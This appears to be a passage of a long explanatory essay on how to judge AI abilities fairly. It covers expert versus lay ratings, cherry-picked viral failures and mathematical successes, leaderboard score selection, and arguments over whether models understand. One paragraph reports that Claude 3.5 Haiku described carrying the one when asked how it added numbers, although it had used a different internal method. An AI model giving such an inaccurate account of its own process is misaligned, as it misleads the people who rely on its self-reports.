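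*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's advice about medicines with physicians' advice in 70 cases. The researchers classed the three evaluators as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. The expert found factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 46% for the beginner and 33% for the advanced evaluator. The expert also found the most errors in the physicians' answers, 17%, compared with 6% for the beginner.

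The advanced evaluator reported fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did, so more expertise did not consistently mean finding more errors. There was only one evaluator at each level, however, so the difference could reflect how strict each person was. Even the beginner almost always preferred the physicians' answers, so a person may need little expertise to choose correctly when one answer is much better.

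In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, other physicians, whatever their region or years of practice, ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta's AI above those of verified doctors. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* reports that a reviewer considered 16% of an AI's radiation oncology answers potentially harmful, compared with 13% of clinical experts' answers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

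The quality of the human answers probably explains some of this disagreement. A doctor replying on a public website may write two hurried sentences. In one comparison, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer more accurate than a human one, but the AI answer was about 290 words long and the human one 55, as *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* notes. Specialists' preference for the AI in such a comparison does not show that it would beat a colleague who spent an hour on the question.

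Specialists can also miss faults they do not check for. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had five hospital physicians rate AI answers to questions about their own difficult cases. The physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant, and they apparently did not look up the references.

### Law professors who preferred the AI

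The strongest evidence against the expected pattern comes from law. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 American professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask outside class, and each answered some of them. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered them, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

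The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a professor's 75% of the time, and each of the 16 chose the AI's answer at least 56% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

Salinas and colleagues found no clear sign that the professors who wrote the best answers judged the AI's answers more harshly, as would be expected if only the best specialists could see what was wrong with them. The professors also agreed with each other more than a shared liking for AI could explain, and they agreed most on policy questions, which have no single correct answer.

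Style does not seem to explain the result either. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Longer answers still did better, but the AI won more often than its answers' length, clarity, confidence and other measurable features of style predicted.

The weakest professor won 3% of contests against the AI and the strongest won 51%, so the AI was roughly as good as the best professor in the group at this task. The task was narrow. A model can learn to write short explanations of established contract law from many textbooks, and this is much less demanding than advising a client whose documents are incomplete.

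*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports an experiment with the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. A human committee and GPT-4o marked the same exam papers, all written by language models. GPT-4o was given the correct legal analysis but still rated the papers far higher than the committee did, above all for their use of legal provisions and their logic. No lay people marked the papers, but they might well have overrated them too, since GPT-4o's comments dealt mainly with surface features.

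Salinas and colleagues did not ask lay people to rate the answers in their study either. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's. Lay readers and law professors may therefore both favor AI answers, although they judged different texts and the professors had better grounds for their choice.

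### Professional interest

Specialists may also mark AI down because it threatens their work. This may have affected a European Broadcasting Union test (EBU, 2025). In June and July 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

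The journalists knew they were judging AI, and their employers compete with it for audiences. They had no human answers to compare, so we don't know how many issues they would have found in a colleague's work. Anyone can check whether a source is missing or doesn't match the answer, and the journalists' professional interest could not create such errors. That interest could more easily affect which errors they called significant, defined in the BBC/EBU guidance as those that could materially mislead the user.

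Hiding the source prevents this bias only if the specialists cannot guess it. In the radiation oncology study, physicians correctly identified 72% of the AI's answers and 78% of the clinicians'. The trained writers who judged literary passages may have recognised AI prose too. In the first set, they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. That would happen if the AI and human passages were equally good, but the writers recognised the AI in 47% of pairs, always voted against it in those pairs, and split the remaining 53% evenly.

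The effect of fine-tuning does not show whether the trained writers disliked the passages or the idea of AI, because fine-tuning made the AI both better at imitation and harder to recognise. The writers named specific faults, sometimes independently, which suggests that they were not simply rejecting passages they thought were by AI. Asking them to guess the author after each choice would have helped, because their choices in pairs where they guessed wrong would show what they thought of the writing itself.

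Professional self-interest is a poor explanation for why some specialists preferred the AI, because the law professors were choosing a possible substitute for part of their own job. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 23 licensed therapists and 150 ordinary users both rated AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. Neither group was good at telling the AI answers from the therapists'.

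Although the AI answers were rated highly, about three quarters of the participants said they would rather seek help from a person, and the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information. They worried about incorrect or harmful advice. The ratings could not reflect that risk because the researchers had checked beforehand that none of the answers was harmful.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers some weeks after the experiment and showed them AI passages that the writers had preferred. One was "pretty horrified", and another worried about having rewarded readability over originality. Many saw a threat to their income. Some came to see the value of writing less in the quality of the finished text and more in the effort and intention behind it, a view that lets a writer reject an AI story without finding fault with the text.

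## Selected failures and selected successes

In a blind comparison, researchers choose the texts before anyone has judged them. Most of the examples people argue about online were shared because somebody had already found them ridiculous or astonishing. A genuine example chosen this way can still give a false idea of what the model usually does.

### The arithmetic of picking examples

A model that answers 99% of questions correctly will make 10,000 mistakes in a million answers, and one that answers 90% correctly will make 100,000. A collection of the twenty funniest mistakes would look much the same for either model.

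Suppose a model solves 2% of hard problems, and a company tries it on 200 of them. If success on one problem does not depend on success on another, the chance that it fails on all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so it has a 98% chance of solving at least one. On average it will solve four, and the company can announce those without mentioning the other 196. The same calculation does not apply to 200 attempts at a single problem, which might all fail because the model cannot solve it.

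The 2% figure is realistic. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a database of AI attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where the success rate was one to two percent early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao welcomed the project because people have little reason to report an AI's failed attempts, and the reports they do make seldom spread.

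How much an example reveals about a model depends on how someone found it. If a person asks one random question, a model that is 90% accurate is ten times as likely to get it wrong as a model that is 99% accurate. If thousands of people search for a blunder, they will find one with either model, so the blunder is almost no evidence of which model they have.

A single success on a problem that nobody had solved proves that a model can do something many people thought it could not, whereas a single failure proves only that the model is not perfect, which few people doubted. People who judge the model by human standards may still conclude far more from a failure on an easy question.

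### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, most models answered "two" when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) calls this a classic trick and notes that ChatGPT got it right if the user first asked it to list the letters. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, correctly answered "three" without that help, though it took about 22 seconds.

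The mistake occurred with other words too. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 English words and found a significant failure rate.

Researchers disagree about why models miscount letters. GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "raw" and "berry". *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that even a model that counts perfectly will go wrong if it hasn't learned how many r's each token contains. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters occurring more than once in a word, and attributed them to the counting itself. Listing the letters first should help under either explanation, because it separates them and gives the model something to count.

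*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models could answer the original strawberry question, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could still fail on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. If they had, a correct answer no longer shows that a model can count letters. The new failures, however, are screenshots picked from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they show that the weakness persisted but not how common it was.

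### The car wash

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, although he needed to have the car there. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Some later clips showed ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a weaker model, but the failure was far from limited to that mode.

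Within days, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each for Opper, a company that gives businesses access to many models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Five models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Another company asked 10,000 people the same question.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 of 10 |
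| GPT-5 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 |
| People | 71.5% |

That week, a person could truthfully have posted either that Claude passed the test or that it failed. If a thousand people had each asked GPT-5 once, about 300 would have had a mistake to share, and the rest would have had no reason to post.

A correct answer could also mislead. Perplexity's Sonar model first gave the right recommendation, to drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

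Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated the cause by varying the distance. They used seven models with downloadable weights, which let them measure how strongly each one favoured "walk" over "drive". This preference weakened smoothly with distance, following much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which was too small to change the answer at short distances. Six of the seven models answered "walk" for short trips and switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

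More reasoning usually helped. Horrocks tried the carwash question in ordinary chat products in May and reported the results in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking switched off, but all except GPT-5.4 passed with it on.

It is hard to say when the failure stopped. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, company researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because models have learned it. But Horrocks found that while DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May after an update, Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. Li and colleagues asked July versions of ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time. The underlying weakness may therefore remain even where developers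 have fixed the famous example.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Erdős posed many mathematical problems, some central to their fields and others obscure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and at the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

That month, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" for which it had found solutions. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" ones, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with the solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the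 post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

GPT-5 did find ten existing solutions, and Bloom thought its ability to search the literature was impressive. But these cases were not evidence that it could find a new proof, because people had already found all ten. The section by Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke in OpenAI's fuller account, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), correctly describes the solutions as previously published.

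Others have also struggled to tell new results from rediscovered ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI and human experts went through 700 conjectures marked "open" and addressed 13. Solutions to eight of those had already been published, and the other five seemed new. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature.

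A new solution can also be less impressive than the problem's age suggests. Tao points out, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier problems. Hardly anyone may have tried to solve a problem that stayed open for 50 years.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Neither objection applies to the best results of 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof. An expert had publicly vouched for the problem's importance about five weeks before the announcement. Bloom recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that on 16 April he put it on a list of the top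 ten Erdős problems, in reply to people who had concluded from AI's earlier successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with certificates from Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. This means people can know that a proof is valid without trusting the model or OpenAI, though they still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

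In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about a century of agent time if they all ran throughout. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies seeing it. The dispute affects how much of the idea came from AI, but not whether the proof is correct.

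Companies chose which of these results to announce, just as Weil did, and they may have left out many failures. But we don't need to count the failures to know whether AI can solve important open problems, because a model that solves one after a thousand failed attempts has still solved it. Weil's examples misled people because GPT-5 had not done what he said it had.

The failures matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know how often a model will succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August. Bloom chose them in advance for their interest and difficulty, and thought that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance, and Lean checked the result. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other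 four models solved none.

The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean. OpenAI may also have spent far more than $300 on each problem it announced. Still, two solutions of that quality are a remarkable result, and GPT-6 Astra failed on the other 66 problems.

A record of selected successes is weak evidence of ordinary reliability. A mathematician can use a model that fails 98% of the time, because the proof checker Lean will identify the four valid proofs among 200 attempts. But a tenant asking about a lease needs a model that is nearly always right the first time.

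### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can select scores as well as examples. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about two standard deviations, or 22 points, above its true level. On the leaderboard's scale,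 a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of head-to-head votes.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any developer may test several versions, under rules public since March 2024, and that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that this gain fades as new users vote. It also promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

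LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, and its estimate is more believable than the simulations by Singh and colleagues, which put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place but about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of these researchers also work for Cohere, which enters its own models. But the overlapping margins of error do not answer their criticism, because a company that may keep its best score can exploit chance differences.

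Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed a larger problem, that companies able to discard poor results have a strong incentive to tune models for the leaderboard. Fresh votes cannot correct for such tuning. When Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

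A developer can also choose which benchmark to quote. Suppose two equally good models take ten benchmarks and luck decides which one leads on each. Each developer has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of finding at least one benchmark on which its own model leads.

The scoring rule can also make a model look better than it is. In their work on the car wash, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as replacing a couch too heavy to carry with a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice every time the requirement applied, but it also acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of cases where it did not. Its average across both halves is (100 + 82) / 2 = 91%, which moved it from first place to fourth. Scoring only the first half overstated the performance of all ten models.

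Selection can also make models look worse. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 similar traps by keeping questions that a strong model failed and rewriting those it passed. The best of 12 models avoided only 54.8%. Wu and colleagues say that they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses and that it does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. A headline that quoted only the percentage would leave this out.

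### What to find out about an example

An example is hard to interpret without the exact model, the date and the settings. Even the surrounding instructions can change the result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 20 runs when it received only a short method for reasoning. When the same method was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in six of 20 runs with one prompt and in none with the other.

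The number of attempts matters for a perfect record as well as for a single success. A model that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in ten out of ten attempts about 6% of the time, so even the best results in Wunderlich's test could come from a model that fails fairly often.

It also matters whether someone chose the task before or after seeing the result. People are more likely to write a paper when the AI was useful, so research papers can hide this kind of selection. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 717 records of open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI, but 196 of those records concern problems that remain open or only partly resolved. Thirty-six records, some of which may be among those 196, concern problems first proposed in 2026, so few people can have tried them. Tasks can also be mislabeled. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research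 problems, dropped one in October after an audit found the answer in the existing literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom observe that most people who announced AI proofs have not published their prompts, so it is unclear whether a skilled mathematician steered the search. A public wiki does record AI contributions to Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* counts about 60 entries there for AI working alone and more than 110 in which people played a significant part.

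Finally, other people should be able to repeat the result. Anyone can run a published Lean proof through the checker, but this only confirms the theorem, not how readily the model found the proof. Testing that requires giving the same model the same problem, which outsiders cannot do while a company keeps the model private. A viral failure is much easier to test, because anyone with access to the same model can ask the question ten times in new conversations, then change a detail and ask again.

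## Arguments over whether performance shows understanding

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it answers correctly, but not whether it understands the answer. People who accept the same test results still disagree about whether the model understands. Some think a model understands a subject if it can solve a wide range of new problems in it. Others also require that the right kind of process produce the solutions, or that the model connect words to the world, which they doubt it can learn to do from text. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) concludes that whether a model understands depends entirely on the criteria used.

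### What researchers believe

In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops and studies language software, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of these researchers, 51% thought that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" if it had enough data and computing power. The share rose to 67% for a model that also learned from other data, such as images.

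The survey left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the meaning they preferred, so two researchers could agree about everything a text-only model would be able to do and still give opposite answers. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought such a model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers on both continents read much the same papers, so this gap probably reflects different ideas of understanding more than different evidence.

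Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, even in principle. At least 15% of respondents must therefore have believed that a text-only model could understand language but that no such test could measure how well. For these respondents, a higher benchmark score would have been little evidence of greater understanding.

Only 17% of the same researchers agreed that larger versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, the researchers guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

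In a later survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and reason as broadly as a person. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents considered this unlikely or very unlikely. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as being about language models, but the question covered all current approaches to AI.

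The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them from universities and a fifth from companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other physical AI, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. The question behind that figure was also about where current methods will lead, so a researcher could have given that answer while thinking very highly of existing models.

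Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". The proofs and agents of 2026 show that progress continued, but they do not prove that scaling alone was enough, because developers also changed their training methods, mainly by using much more reinforcement learning.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked more directly about existing systems. They surveyed 303 researchers in fields such as NLP, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025, and 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. When respondents picked intelligent entities from a list, the systems ranked between ants and amoebas.

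More than 80% of respondents to Højer and colleagues' survey said that intelligence involves generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and students and senior researchers hardly differed on this. Yet about 56% of the students considered language models intelligent, while about 77% of the senior researchers did not. The survey defined generalisation as handling new types of data and situations well. A student may see a program that nobody has written before as a new situation, while a senior researcher may see it as a slight variation on many programs in the training data. They would then agree on the criterion but disagree about whether the model had met it. Most respondents (62%) thought that no existing test measured intelligence adequately.

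Only 36% of respondents said the systems lacked language understanding. Højer and colleagues regard this as a shift from the even split in a 2022 survey, but the comparison is weak. The 2022 survey asked what some text-only model could achieve, while theirs asked people to tick the abilities that current systems lacked. An unticked box doesn't mean a respondent thought the systems had the ability, since 47% also didn't mark the systems as lacking a body.

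### The case that models are shallow

The best-known argument that language models lack understanding comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this was only one part of a broader criticism of large models, their training data and the harm that synthetic text could do. People later turned the phrase "stochastic parrot" into a slogan about what any language model could ever be.

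Bender and Alexander Koller had explained the reasoning a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU*, with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and pretends to be one of them. It can manage small talk, but then a bear attacks the other person, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them as a defence. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that nobody could learn this link from the words alone.

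Other critics point to failures that seem incompatible with understanding. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and models' scores fell. They fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Models have improved, but *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still found significant failures in seemingly simple situations.

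*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, challenges the inference from good exam results to understanding. Two of the colleagues, Vafa and Mullainathan, also ran the experiments on how people generalise from one answer to another. An exam samples only a few of the questions someone might face, but that is enough to test people because they misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and a good exam detects all of them.

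In the formal version, f* is the correct interpretation of a concept and F is the set of interpretations that people might have, right or wrong. A set of questions S is a sufficient test for people if

f in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*.

Any person who answers every question in S correctly has understood the concept. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside F, and then the model can answer every question in S correctly and still get others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

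"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" found that the models tested defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme. It then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

Models that can define a concept but fail to use it, a failure called potemkin understanding, give a serious reason not to treat a model's exam score like a student's. But this objection assumes that people who can define a concept can nearly always use it, and teachers meet students who recite a definition perfectly and cannot apply it. The objection is also limited to a particular kind of test, since a model that passes many varied tests of using a concept does not show this failure.

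### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Another involved ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there too. The other two involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a program checked every move.

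Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had room to continue. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the tower with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but not the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained few examples of the larger river puzzles.

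Many commentators took the results as proof that the models could not reason. Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, that some of the puzzles were impossible. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen also argued that the solutions to the large tower puzzles were too long for the models to write out, and reported that models could write a short program that solved them. He had meant the reply partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

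The objection about length explains less, because the models were already failing at ten discs. A tower of n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. At about ten tokens a move, that list takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. The list for 15 discs would exceed the limit about five times over, since it has 32,767 moves and needs some 330,000 tokens.

Occasional slips could explain more of the collapse, because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would have these chances of finishing without an error:

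| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model's grasp of the rules is the same in every row. Slips would also explain why the correct procedure did not help, since someone who knows how to do a long calculation can still make a mistake in it. But they are a poor explanation for the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

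Two later experiments support parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of length by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The models still began to fail at around eight discs. When the researchers used only river crossings that had solutions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used fresh copies of a small model for each move of a 20-disc tower and had them vote on the move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. But the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result shows that a model can apply the rule very reliably but doesn't show that it can organise a million steps by itself.

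The Apple paper is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure in one go, but much weaker evidence that they did not understand the procedure.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished what someone knows from what they show on a particular occasion. Someone who can multiply may still make mistakes in a noisy room. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine's failure may reflect the test conditions, and that a fair comparison should put people and machines under similar limits or give each a version of the task that suits it.

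In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Andrew Lampinen describes a clear case of an unequal comparison between people and models. Earlier researchers had tested both on sentences in which one clause sits inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabins holds are rusty", and the models had done worse. But only the people had received instructions and practice before the test. When Lampinen put a few examples in front of the test sentences, large models did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

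In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf accuse critics of two kinds of human-centred bias. The first is overlooking obstacles like those Lampinen removed. The second is dismissing a model's successful method because people do not use it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by an unfamiliar method, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

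A critic could say that Claude does not understand addition, because it combines two partial methods and gives a false account of them. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the combination works on sums in general. If it does, the critic needs a reason to require the school method other than that people use it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take a middle position in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that research on models' inner workings makes it increasingly hard to describe the models as mere imitators, but also that models, unlike people, use several different mechanisms side by side.

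### Results that memorised text cannot explain

The proofs that models found in 2026 are the clearest evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have read, because nobody had written those proofs before. But the proofs do not show how the models found them, and it is easier to study how small networks reach their answers.

Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a neural network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This resembles adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 makes 3. The training data included the answers for only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised those answers and failed on the rest. After much more training, it got the others right too.

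The researchers found that the network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle. It combined the angles using identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This gives the right remainder even for pairs that were not in the network's training data. The network had gone from memorising to calculating, using a method few people would choose. The result refutes the general argument that a system trained to predict the next item can only repeat its examples, though it does not show that a large model moves from memorising to calculating in medicine or law.

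Evidence about what models represent internally needs more caution. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a simple statistical method to read the latitude and longitude of places from the internal numbers of Meta's Llama-2, and many people concluded that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, got a rough map from an untrained network and argue that finding such a pattern is not evidence of understanding.

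Their comparison is not quite fair, because they fed noisy coordinates into the untrained network, while Llama-2 received only the names of places. But they are right that a network can contain information without using it. Researchers can check whether the information is used by changing the internal pattern and seeing whether the output changes to match. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), with a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they altered the model's internal record of a square, it began predicting moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using the record.

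### What a failure or a success can show

A failure is good evidence of a missing ability if it continues after researchers remove the likely obstacles, for example by rewording the question, allowing more room for working or providing a tool. In an example from Lin, language models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44 on a set of genetics questions, while a model that could consult genetic databases scored 0.83. The low scores showed that the models did not have the facts stored, but were little evidence of whether they could do the research.

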